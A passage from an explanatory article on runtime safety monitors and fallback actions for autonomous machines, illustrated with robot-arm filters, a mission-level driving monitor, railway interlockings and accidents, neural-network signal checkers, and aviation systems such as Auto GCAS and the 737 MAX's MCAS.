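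A filter can also stop a task by pushing the machine into situations that its training didn't cover. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* with a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always in the direct path. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run. A filter prevented all collisions, but the arm then completed only 5% of its tasks with one of the two AI models and 40% with the other. The filter steered the arm around the obstacle to places that were missing from the models' training demonstrations.

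Huang and colleagues trained without the filter, using the same number of demonstrations but making them more varied, for example by approaching the sponge along curved paths or from the side. With the filter on, task success rose to between 65% and 90%, depending on the task, the model and the kind of variety. This may be the more practical remedy for large models, since it requires neither the filter nor unsafe situations during training.

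The way a filter intervenes can also affect how much the AI continues to rely on it. Cao and colleagues compared hard switching with their own system, which blends the AI's command with a safe one, on a cart that balances a pole. The backup controller steered the cart towards the centre of its track, while the AI's task was to reach a point up to 20 centimetres away. With hard switching and an off-centre target, the intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 training steps. With blending, the AI kept relying less on the backup. This doesn't contradict the proof by Oh and colleagues, because a backup that pulls the cart away from a safe target is far from an ideal filter.

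The filter is still necessary after training. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies to the filtered action, so the policy does not inherit it. When Huang and colleagues switched off the robot arm's filter, one of the models they had trained on varied demonstrations avoided the obstacle in 65% to 80% of runs, and in only 35% to 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

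### Can the machine still finish its task?

The stalled drone passed every safety check. To detect the problem, a monitor has to check whether the drone can still complete its task after the next command. This is the earlier test for recoverable states, with task completion added as a condition.

Suppose a hospital robot has 30 minutes to deliver a medicine and the journey takes 22. It can stop for five minutes once and still arrive on time, but a second five-minute stop makes the delivery two minutes late, even though each stop is safe in itself. The monitor should stop the robot the first time if that is simplest, but the second time it should send the robot around the obstacle if that slower route is also safe.

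In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) built a monitor of this kind for a simulated car. The car must pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted zones and reach its goal on limited fuel. The monitor predicts the effects of each high-level command several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, or could no longer complete the mission. The fallback is to slow down and stay in lane.

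They then injected faults into the commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, in 108 runs per method. The car completed 44% of its missions without a monitor and 73% with theirs. Three monitors that checked only driving safety left the success rate between 40% and 48% and detected none of the mission faults, since a car can skip a checkpoint while driving safely.

A monitor that checked only whether the car was breaking a mission rule at that moment detected faults in 41% of runs, but the success rate stayed at 44% because by then it was often too late. Predicting one step ahead gave 52% success with about 17 fallbacks per run. Predicting four steps ahead raised success to 72% and reduced fallbacks to about 5 per run. The monitor with the longer prediction still raised false alarms, rejecting 8% of feasible commands in a small test without faults.

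Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs in which their monitor failed to save the mission even though the fallback was active. The car violated driving safety in 24 of them and entered a restricted zone in the other 6. Most of the failures happened in dense traffic, where slowing down and staying in lane may not be enough. Tsai and Hariri blame the weak fallback more than fault detection, though the monitor detected the mission problem late or not at all in 9 of the runs.

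Their algorithm may contribute to this because it tests the AI's command against both driving safety and the mission, but sends the fallback without testing it against either. If the monitor applied the same prediction to several possible fallbacks, it could choose one that keeps the mission possible. If none does, it should send the safest one and give up the mission, unless failing the mission is also dangerous, as it might be for the patient waiting for the medicine.

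## Railways: why refusing a command can be safe

If a signalling system rejects a request to let a waiting train go, the signal stays red and the train stays stopped, which is its safe state. A rejection therefore has the same effect as a no-op. This works because engineers designed railways so that a train may move only with explicit permission and most faults remove that permission. The design gives less protection once a train is moving, and an AI system that reads signals can undo it.

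### A route request at a small station

An interlocking controls the signals and points (movable rails that send a train onto one track or another) in an area and prevents conflicting train movements. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (Busard, Cappart and colleagues, 2015) describes the interlocking at Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes. A signaller there might, for example, request the route from signal KM to track 045.

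1. The interlocking checks whether another route has already reserved any of the four sets of points or three track sections that this one needs.
2. If none has, it locks them for this route and commands the points to the right positions.
3. It compares the positions that the points report with the positions it commanded.
4. It checks that no train occupies any section of the route.
5. It turns signal KM green.

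Once the train has passed, the interlocking turns the signal red again and releases each part of the route only after the train has left that part.

Every failed check leaves the signal red. If the signaller has already set the conflicting route from signal CM to track 044, the request ends at the first step and nothing moves. If a stone jams one set of points, the request ends at the third step, with some points moved and the signal still red. Neither case requires the interlocking to select a fallback, because the signal was already red. Refusing a request can't break the interlocking's rules because they are prohibitions, unlike the rule that a level-crossing barrier must be down by a deadline.

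Withdrawing permission, unlike refusing it, can be unsafe. A train at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 640 metres to stop. If a green signal turns red when the train is 200 metres away, the train will pass it, and if the interlocking also unlocked the route, the points could move under the wheels. Interlockings therefore generally keep a cancelled route locked until an approaching train has stopped or has had enough time to stop.

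The interlocking also relies on data that engineers write by hand for each station. Busard and colleagues turned the Namêche data into a model and had a program check 139 rules against every state the model could reach. They then deliberately assigned the wrong lock to one set of points, and the program found a sequence in which the points moved beneath a train. When they left out one lock, it found a collision. In both cases, the interlocking granted something it should have refused, which a safe default cannot prevent.

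### Permission that needs power

The interlocking detects trains with track circuits, which *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) explains in detail. A current flows through the rails of each section and feeds a relay, a switch operated by an electromagnet. While the current flows, the magnet holds the relay's contacts together, and the signal can show green or yellow. When a train enters the section, its wheels short the circuit. The magnet loses its current, the contacts drop apart and the signal turns red.

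A broken wire or a failed power supply also cuts off the current, with the same result. The relay cannot distinguish a fault from a train, and it doesn't need to. What makes this work is the choice of code, in which current means "clear" and no current means "danger". With the opposite code, where a train switches a current on to turn the signal red, a broken wire would leave the signal green with a train standing behind it. (A total power cut puts out the red lamp as well, so railways generally instruct drivers to treat an unlit signal as red.)

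Computers are harder to make safe, because a processor that crashes may leave its output stuck on. Vital processors, as railway engineers call computers built for safety functions, therefore commonly give permission by repeatedly switching their output on and off. A circuit powers a relay only while the switching continues. If the processor loses power, or freezes with the output either on or off, the relay opens and the signal turns red. Many designs also compare several processors and cut the power if their results differ.

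### How the safe default failed at Clapham Junction

Railway engineers distinguish right-side failures, which leave the railway safe, from wrong-side failures, which don't. The best-known British wrong-side failure began on 27 November 1988, when technicians brought a new signal into use near Clapham Junction in London. One of them should have removed an old wire from the relay room, but he only disconnected it at the relay and left it loose, with the other end still attached to a fuse.

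The loose end eventually touched its old terminal and fed current into the new signal's circuit. On the morning of 12 December, a train was standing in the section beyond the signal. The relay for that section opened as it should, but the current bypassed it through the old wire and the signal did not turn red. A crowded commuter train passed the signal and ran into the back of the first train. The accident killed 35 people and injured nearly 500.

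The relay was not at fault. Its design protects against missing current, which is what most electrical faults cause, but this fault supplied current that should not have been there. A fail-safe default protects only against faults that have the same effect as refusing a command, and this one had the same effect as giving permission.

*Summary of learning* (2023), from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes how the signalling computer for the Cambrian Coast line in Wales failed to load temporary speed restrictions after an automatic restart on 20 October 2017. Four trains ran without them, and one approached a level crossing much too fast for people there to get adequate warning. Missing data is safe only if it would have allowed something, because a train without permission to move stays where it is, but a train runs at the normal speed when a speed restriction is missing.

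British railways tightened their rules for designing and testing signalling after Clapham, but RAIB has since investigated six incidents in which people applied those rules wrongly. At London Waterloo in 2017, engineers left temporary test wiring in place, which disconnected a set of points from the interlocking, and a passenger train hit a stationary engineering train at low speed. In *Report 19/2018* (2018) on that accident, RAIB expressed concern that the industry was forgetting the lessons of Clapham. RAIB also opened a preliminary examination of a wrong-side failure near Welshpool on 15 September 2026, in the European Train Control System (ETCS), which sends permissions to trains electronically.

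### Train protection

The model of Namêche assumes that trains obey signals. In practice, a red signal stops a train only if someone or something applies the brakes. The Automatic Warning System on the trains at Clapham sounded a horn before any signal that was not green and applied the brakes unless the driver cancelled the warning. But the horn was the same for yellow and red, so a driver who cancelled it out of habit could still run past a red signal.

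Automatic train protection (ATP) does more. It receives the train's movement authority, meaning how far the train may go, and the speed limits along the way. It applies the emergency brake if the train is going faster than the highest speed at which it could still stop in time. The car with 45 metres of clear road needed the same recoverability test. If the brakes take two seconds to act, the train at 30 metres per second needs about 700 metres to stop, so ATP must intervene at least that far before the end of the authority.

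ATP is therefore a monitor with a real fallback action, braking, which can fail like any other. Most obviously, braking needs grip between wheel and rail. If wet leaves reduce the achievable deceleration from 0.7 to 0.3 metres per second squared, the same train needs 1,560 metres to stop.

RAIB's *Report 08/2026* (2026) gives an example of the consequences. On 21 October 2024, a train on a single-track line in Wales should have waited in a passing loop near Talerddig for another to pass. According to RailUK's *RAIB provides update on Mid Wales passenger train collision*, the driver braked on the approach, and about 40 seconds later the data recorder registered a demand for emergency braking, which stayed in place until the collision. The wheels slid throughout. The train left the loop and ran down a steep and exceptionally slippery gradient without slowing. It hit the oncoming train about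 1,080 metres beyond where it should have stopped, and one passenger died.

The train had two systems for putting sand on the rails to improve grip. The automatic one failed, and the driver did not use the manual one. Lancefield (2026) reports in *Train crash could have been avoided if driver had used emergency system* that investigators calculated the train would have stopped in the loop if the driver had used the manual one together with the emergency brake. Braking was the right command, but it was not sufficient, and nothing further down the line was designed to keep an overrunning train off the occupied track.

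### Checking the path that a neural network proposes

Driverless metros have run since the 1980s, but they depend on special equipment along the track, as Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*. To run without a driver on ordinary lines, a train has to recognise signals and obstacles by itself, which usually means using a neural network. Boucault and colleagues, who work for the French railway safety authority, consider it difficult to formally demonstrate such a network's accuracy with current methods.

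One way round this is to let the network propose an answer and have a simpler program check it. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) presents a proof of concept by the software company CLEARSY and UIC, the international railway association. The task is to find out how far the track ahead is clear.

1. A neural network looks at the image from one front camera and proposes a path along the track.
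2. A safety controller looks for rails along the left and right edges of that path in the image from a second camera.
3. It checks that the path has the geometry of real track, with parallel rails 1,435 millimetres apart and plausible curves and slopes.
4. If both checks succeed, it calculates the distance to the end of the path and sends this to the train as the free distance. If not, it sends zero.

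The developers trained the network on only 650 images from a train simulation game and got an accuracy of about 90%. That would be far too low for a safety system on its own, but, as with Simplex, the safety argument doesn't depend on the network. The developers aim to show that the free distance the controller reports is always shorter than the real one. This requires a correct formula, a correct program, reliable hardware and one assumption about the world, that nothing except clear track looks like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart.

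The assumption is probably the weakest part. A person lying between the rails, for example, might leave both rails visible. Henon also says that cameras without zoom measure distance poorly and that a real system would combine several kinds of sensor. Lecomte (2025) describes the same approach in *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* and also says that industrial use needs further work.

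A free distance of zero is a refusal for a stationary train but a command to brake for a moving one. Whether braking is safe depends on what the controller reported before. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second and the last verified distance was 500 metres. With the same brakes as before, it stops within about 330 metres, on track that the controller has already checked. Like the robot in an unmapped building, the train is safe from stationary obstacles as long as it can always stop within the checked distance, and a sudden zero only delays it.

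It could cause long delays, though. If the network failed on one image in ten and the camera took ten images a second, the train would receive a zero about once a second. The train could instead keep using the last verified distance, minus the distance it has travelled since, much as Black-Box Simplex keeps its last good plan. This wouldn't account for anyone who had stepped onto the track in the meantime.

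### A rejection that removed a stop signal

KI-LOK, a German research project, used a similar checker and got a worrying result. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) simulated a train crossing a small shunting yard. A neural network processed real photographs of the line to detect signals, and a conventional controller drove the train based on the network's output. Each step of the simulation had a 25% chance of changing something in the yard, such as the state of a signal; otherwise, the train moved.

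They tested two monitors. The first was a safety shield with a map of where the signals are. It ignored reports of signals at other places, and if the network missed a signal on the map, the shield stopped the train in front of that signal. The second, the certificate checker, used ordinary image processing to look for the shapes that a reported sign should contain, and discarded the report if it could not find them. Each row of the table is based on 500 runs, which ended when the train got into a dangerous situation or could go no further.

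| Safety shield | Reports that the checker examined | Distance travelled | Runs without danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | none | 6.4 | 100% |
| No | all except stop signals | 6.1 | 100% |
| No | all | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Yes | none | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Yes | all except stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% |
| Yes | all | 216.8 | 63.0% |

The 100% in the first row means little because the network often reported stop signals that did not exist, and in every run the train halted at the first of these before it got near a real signal. The shield removed the problem by ignoring such reports. The train then covered nearly 40 times the distance, but 17.2% of the runs became dangerous because the network still missed real signals.

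Adding the checker to the shield raised the share of dangerous runs from 17.2% to 37.0%, when it should have made the train safer or, at worst, slower. The share rose although the train covered less ground. Gruteser and colleagues examined the runs and found this sequence. The signal ahead gives permission to proceed, the network reports it correctly, and the shield's check passes because there is a signal at the expected place. The signal then changes back to stop. The network may report this correctly too, but the checker fails to recognise the sign and discards the report. The controller receives nothing new, so the earlier permission remains in force and the train runs past the stop signal.

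Rejecting information is different from rejecting a command. When an interlocking refuses a request, the signal stays red. When the checker rejects a report, the controller keeps using its earlier information, in this case that the train could go, like an actuator that holds its last command. It is safe to discard a false "proceed", but discarding a true "stop" is about the worst error the checker could make.

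The rows in which the checker left stop signals alone support this explanation. With the shield on, exempting stop signals raised the safe share from 63.0% to 80.4%. The remaining gap to 82.8% is small enough to be chance with 500 runs per row. Without the shield, the exemption let all the false stop signals through again, and the train got no further than 6.1 units.

The checker's earlier test results gave the team no warning because they covered only right and wrong detections, not what the train does after a rejection. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) tested the checker on 28,283 generated images with three versions of the network. It reduced false detections from between 3,545 and 5,944 per version to at most three. It also discarded 10% to 15% of the correct detections, which they described as a minor loss. They were mainly worried about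 false permissions, which the checker is good at preventing.

Gruteser and colleagues plan to improve the shield to protect better against missed signals. One option would be to copy the track circuit and let every permission expire within moments unless a new, confirmed detection renews it. Any discarded report would then stop the train, regardless of its content. The train would also stop much more often, because the checker discards many correct detections.

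### Faults that train protection does not cover

*D8.3* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025), a safety analysis for the EU research partnership Europe's Rail, examines whether the AI driving a driverless train has to be reliable if ATP stops any train that goes too fast or too far. One component, the automatic driving module, controls traction, braking and doors. Its designers want to build it to Basic Integrity, the lowest and cheapest of the industry's reliability levels, partly to keep it compatible with trains that have a driver.

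For each function of the module, Foreste and colleagues asked what a failure could lead to and which independent safeguards would still prevent an accident. They treat ATP as a complete safeguard against speeding and against running past the movement authority if its data is correct. The Cambrian trains show that this condition matters. They then calculated how often each function could fail without making the railway less safe than it should be. The table gives some of the results, and the last column is for a fleet of 1,000 trains in constant operation.

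| Function of the driving module | Tolerable failures per hour | Level required | One failure in the fleet every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage low adhesion | 1 in 100,000 | Basic Integrity | 4 days |
| Regulate traction and braking | 1 in 10 million | 2 | 14 months |
| Request the holding brake | 1 in 10 million | 2 | 14 months |
| Start opening the doors | 1 in a billion | 4 (the highest) | 114 years |

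Foreste and colleagues could not conclude that Basic Integrity is enough for the module, and they say the specification has to change. For example, existing equipment prevents the doors from opening while the train is running, but a train can also stop in the wrong place and open its doors where there is no platform. The current ATP would not intervene, because the train is neither going too fast nor too far along. The researchers propose checking that the train is lined up with the platform, but this check doesn't exist yet.

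They also suggest documenting safeguards that the analysis may have missed, or having a more reliable component supervise the module's dangerous outputs. ATP's independence is valuable only for the hazards engineers designed it for. Trains need other safeguards against rolling away while passengers are boarding and against setting off with somebody caught in a door.

### When a stopped train is in danger

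All of these systems treat a stationary train as safe, and usually it is. Fire is the clearest exception. Foreste and colleagues want a burning train to continue to a station or rescue point, stop there and open its doors. At 100 km/h, a train 4 km from the end of a tunnel could be outside in less than two and a half minutes. If it stopped at once, the passengers would have to walk out through the smoke.

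ATP can stop a train but cannot drive it to a station, so if the driving module fails during a fire, the train can no longer drive to safety. The train therefore has to be fail-operational until it reaches the rescue point. Foreste and colleagues leave open whether the driving module should meet a higher standard for this reason or another component should take over traction.

Whether to stop or continue may also depend on how the AI classifies what is ahead. In an example from Boucault and colleagues, a driverless train applies its emergency brake if its perception system reports a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, but accelerates to the maximum permitted speed if the system reports smoke. Mistaking a tree for a rock does not matter, because the train brakes either way. But if the system mistakes a rock for smoke, the train speeds up towards the rock, and if it mistakes smoke for a rock,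 the train could stop beside a fire. A monitor that flags the classification as unreliable therefore has no safe default action.

The passenger alarm raises the same problem. Under European guidance for trains with a driver, the brakes should come on ten seconds after a passenger pulls the alarm, unless the driver acknowledges it. The driver can override the braking and choose a better place to stop. On a driverless train, the acknowledgement might have to come from a control centre, and Foreste and colleagues warn that the connection may not work everywhere on the line. If the train brakes because nobody answered, it could stop in a tunnel, perhaps with a fire on board.

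Even without a fire, passengers will eventually try to leave a stopped train. The hazards listed in the analysis include panic on a train that has shut down on the line and passengers being unable to get out in an emergency. European rules require a device that lets passengers open a door themselves at speeds below 10 km/h. This lets them escape but can also put them on the track. Even if the train has no staff, someone must then be responsible for stopping trains coming the other way, making sure the overhead line is switched off and telling passengers which way to walk.

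A stopped train can be hit by the train behind it. *RAIB releases publication on collision between two passenger trains* (Gordons LLP, 2026) describes a British accident in which a fault in the Automatic Warning System applied a train's brakes at the wrong time and brought it to an unexpected stop. A second train passed two yellow signals and a red one and hit it at about 49 mph (79 km/h), killing one of the drivers and injuring 162 people. This seems to be the collision south of Bedford on 19 June 2026. *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that alarms went unrecognised in that collision. The fault put the first train into a state its designers regarded as safe, but the train was safe there only if the second train stopped too.

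Finally, staff may work around a refusal when the interlocking can't offer a route, because passengers and freight have to move eventually. RAIB's *Report 04/2026* (2026) concerns an empty passenger train that derailed at 15 mph near Bletchley on 26 June 2025. When it announced the investigation, RAIB explained that a broken-down maintenance machine was blocking the only signalled route from the north end of the platform. The signaller therefore told the driver to pass a red signal and travel in the wrong direction to the next junction, without the interlocking's usual protection. The train derailed at that junction, but nobody was hurt.

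Taking a doubtful safety system out of service can have the same effect. At the Hockham Road level crossing in the east of England, a software-based system showed road users a red or green light. Network Rail, which runs the infrastructure, could not establish that the software was reliable enough, so it switched the system off while making improvements. Drivers then had to telephone the signaller for permission to cross. RAIB found that this change was a factor in a 2016 collision there between a train and a tractor, which seriously injured the person using the crossing.

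## Aviation: autopilots, automatic recovery and handing over to the pilot

Every fallback for an aeroplane in flight has to keep it flying. The aeroplane cannot stop and wait safely, as a train can at a red signal, because its wings produce lift only while it moves through the air. The nearest equivalent is a holding pattern. Hobbs and colleagues suggest ending a backup plan for fixed-wing aircraft with safe circles, but something still has to control the aircraft, and the fuel eventually runs out.

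Aviation has three main kinds of fallback. An autopilot that cannot continue disconnects and leaves the controls to the crew. Envelope protection carries out as much of a pilot's command as the aircraft can safely manage. Automatic recovery takes the controls, flies a fixed manoeuvre and then returns them to the pilot.

### When the autopilot disconnects

An autopilot compares the aircraft's measured height, heading and speed with the values the crew has selected, and moves the control surfaces to remove the difference. A pilot can disconnect it with a button. It also disconnects itself and sounds an alarm if its sensors disagree or the aircraft leaves the conditions the autopilot was designed for.

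The autopilot then stops sending commands, so the aircraft's next movement depends on its trim and its other computers. If the autopilot had been holding the controls against an imbalance, such as ice on one wing, the aircraft may start to roll as soon as the autopilot disengages. The crew acts as the backup controller, which works if somebody is at the controls, can tell what the aircraft is doing, and has practised flying it in that condition.

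The second and third conditions failed on Air France 447. The flight, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on the night of 1 June 2009. According to the 2012 final report of the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

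The wrong readings lasted about a minute at most. The crew would probably have got through that minute without trouble if they had kept the nose and the engine power roughly where they were. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died. The BEA found that the two co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand or deal with unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

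The autopilot and its backup, the crew, shared a point of failure. The blocked probes disabled the autopilot, deprived the crew of the speed readings they needed, and removed the stall protection that might have saved them. The stall warning made matters worse because its software treated the angle measurements as invalid below a very low measured speed. The warning therefore stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall and could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

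The best immediate action was to hold the present attitude and power, which is close to a no-op. A computer could have done that for a minute while the crew worked out the problem, but it would have needed some evidence that only the airspeed readings were wrong.

### Limiting a command

If a pilot sees a hillside ahead and pulls the stick all the way back, envelope protection, as on modern Airbus airliners, raises the nose only as far as the wing can sustain. A monitor that passed on the whole command could stall the aircraft, and one that rejected it would let the aircraft fly into the hill.

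The same computers limit how hard the aircraft can manoeuvre. In normal operation, they stop an Airbus with its flaps retracted from exceeding about 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity) or banking by more than 67 degrees. The two limits nearly coincide in a level turn, which requires 1/cos φ g at a bank angle φ, or about 2.6 g at 67 degrees.

This kind of fallback resembles the small corrections that left the battery-recycling robot lingering near the terminals. It works better here because the limit is short of the stall, and because a pilot trying to avoid a hillside wants to stay at the limit. But the computers need reliable measurements to calculate the limit. On Air France 447 they lost reliable measurements and withdrew the protection while a startled pilot was pulling back on the stick.

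### How an F-16 recovers from a dive

Neither of these fallbacks helps a pilot who has passed out in a dive. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, when the acceleration drains blood from the brain, and they can also become disoriented or fixated on a target. All of these can lead to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

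The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. The system works as follows.

1. It uses the aircraft's position and motion to predict the path of a recovery manoeuvre.
2. It compares this path with a stored digital map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
3. If a collision is close, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing and the recovery path is about to meet the buffered terrain, it takes control.
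4. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the ground.

Auto GCAS applies the Simplex test for recoverability, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

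The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre. Engineers can verify a single manoeuvre thoroughly in advance, and it needs little computing power in flight, although a computer could work out a better escape for each situation. Pilots also trusted it more because they are trained to do the same thing. Less agile aircraft may not be able to climb over the terrain ahead, so designs for small drones and cargo aircraft choose among three or more manoeuvres. One popular approach in these designs is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still avoid the terrain, then fly it.

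### Why avoiding a collision comes last

According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the designers ranked the collision-avoidance system's requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because real emergencies are so rare that needless or badly flown recoveries could cause more accidents than the system prevents.

Doing no harm means that the system must not put the aircraft out of control or exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand. It therefore stays inactive during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could make the aircraft hit the tanker, and when the aircraft's nose is already too high relative to the airflow. It also stays inactive when the aircraft is too slow, and alerts the pilot. The system checks the subsystems it depends on and does not intervene if one has failed, because with a failed navigation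 unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. In each case, the designers accept some collisions that the system might have prevented.

The second requirement is that the system not interfere with the pilot's work. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. False recoveries can therefore also reduce the number of collisions the system prevents.

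The designers had to decide when an automatic recovery counts as a nuisance to a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. They measured the time available, which is how long the aircraft could wait before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started an aggressive recovery when they felt they had to. The researchers used the pilots' choices and ratings to set the threshold at 1.5 seconds. An intervention with less time than that available doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

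A simplified calculation shows why the limit is a time and not a height. An aircraft diving at speed v and angle γ, which takes t seconds to roll level and then pulls 5 g, loses a height of roughly

v·t·sin γ + v²(1 − cos γ)/(4g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. (One of the five g only cancels the aircraft's weight, which leaves four to bend its path upwards.) For a speed of 400 knots, or 206 metres per second, and a one-second roll, this gives:

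| Dive angle | Height needed to recover | Height with 1.5 seconds to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 50 m | 110 m |
| 45° | 460 m | 680 m |
| 60° | 720 m | 990 m |

A trigger fixed at 680 metres would suit the 45-degree dive, but it would act too late in the steepest dive and would interrupt a pilot in the shallowest who still had about 18 seconds to spare.

*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a different test, under which an activation is nuisance-free only if, among other conditions, at least one control input reaches its limit before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. If a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough, the system could have waited. Under this test, the smooth, early corrections of an ordinary control barrier function count as nuisances.

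F-16 pilots can also choose between the normal setting, which has larger safety buffers, and a setting for low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection.

### Who has the last word?

Hobbs and colleagues list the pilot's ability to interrupt a recovery as a requirement. This protects the pilot against a faulty system, but it also lets a confused pilot override a working one. Mark Skoog, who worked on the test programme, describes this risk in a passage reproduced by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The team at first let pilots override the system at any time. In tests of hard pull-ups, the aircraft lost hundreds of feet of height because of a 0.3-second override, and the team concluded that giving pilots total authority reduced protection.

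In the 45-degree dive above, the aircraft descends 44 metres (about 140 feet) in 0.3 seconds even if nobody touches the stick. Pushing the stick the wrong way loses more height, because the recovery then has to start from a steeper dive. A margin of 1.5 seconds leaves little time to recover from a mistaken override, so it seems reasonable to require a deliberate action for an override and ignore small movements of the stick.

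However, a pilot who is awake can help with the recovery. Popular Science describes two cases over Nevada in 2020 in which the system intervened at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and assisted.

### The record so far

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The manufacturer's count is one higher. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and an executive of the company repeated those figures as a minimum on 2 December 2026, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. (Some F-16s have two seats.)

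Counting a recovery as a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. This is easy in some cases, such as the first save, when the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It is harder when a pilot woke up during the recovery and might have woken without it. A handful of doubtful cases would not change the overall result much, though. The counts leave out needless recoveries, so they can't show the rate of false alarms.

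Shapiro writes that the system was fully functional by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the data lacked flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. With the hours added, Mapes found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. Mapes estimated that each dollar spent on the system would preserve 65 dollars' worth of aircraft. In the final test programme, which ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure.

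Taiwan's F-16s did not yet have the ground collision avoidance system when one crashed into the sea on 6 January 2026. A month earlier, another Taiwanese pilot had passed out and dropped from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before calls from a wingman woke him. Taiwan's aircraft have older, partly analogue flight controls, so engineers had to develop a converter before the system could command them. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports a plan to start fitting the system at the end of 2026 and finish a year later.

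Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming the January crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. The system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it would not have worked if that computer had failed. The US Navy is also adopting Auto GCAS for its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### The 737 MAX: a correction that relied on one sensor

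Boeing's 737 MAX airliner also had an automatic correction, but a much less cautious one. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS. This software tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

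On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. The Indonesian investigators found that MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times. The aircraft then dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a false reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died in the crash.

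The F-16's requirements would have ruled out much of MCAS's design. Auto GCAS does not act if something it depends on has failed, whereas MCAS did not compare the two sensors, a check that would have revealed the fault at once. Auto GCAS also alerts the pilot when it starts and stops, and it ends its manoeuvre when the danger is past. MCAS could act again five seconds after each time the pilots corrected the trim, and the Lion Air crew's manuals did not describe the system.

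Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the tail, so it relied on the crew as the fallback if the automatic system malfunctioned. But the bad sensor also triggered a stall warning and false speed and height warnings, so the pilots faced several alarms at once, much as on Air France 447.

Pilots could cut the electric power to the tail's motor, as Boeing reminded airlines after the first accident. An off switch like this stops further commands but does not undo those already sent. When the Ethiopian crew cut the power, the tail had already moved, and the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure made it extremely hard to turn the trim wheel by hand. The crew restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

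The redesigned MCAS, which US regulators approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and weakly enough that pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

Neither accident involved machine learning. The A330's autopilot and MCAS followed rules that engineers had written, and the problems came from the measurements those rules used and the assumptions behind them about the crew. Using a neural network in the main controller does not remove these problems from the fallback.

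### Standards for functions that nobody can fully verify

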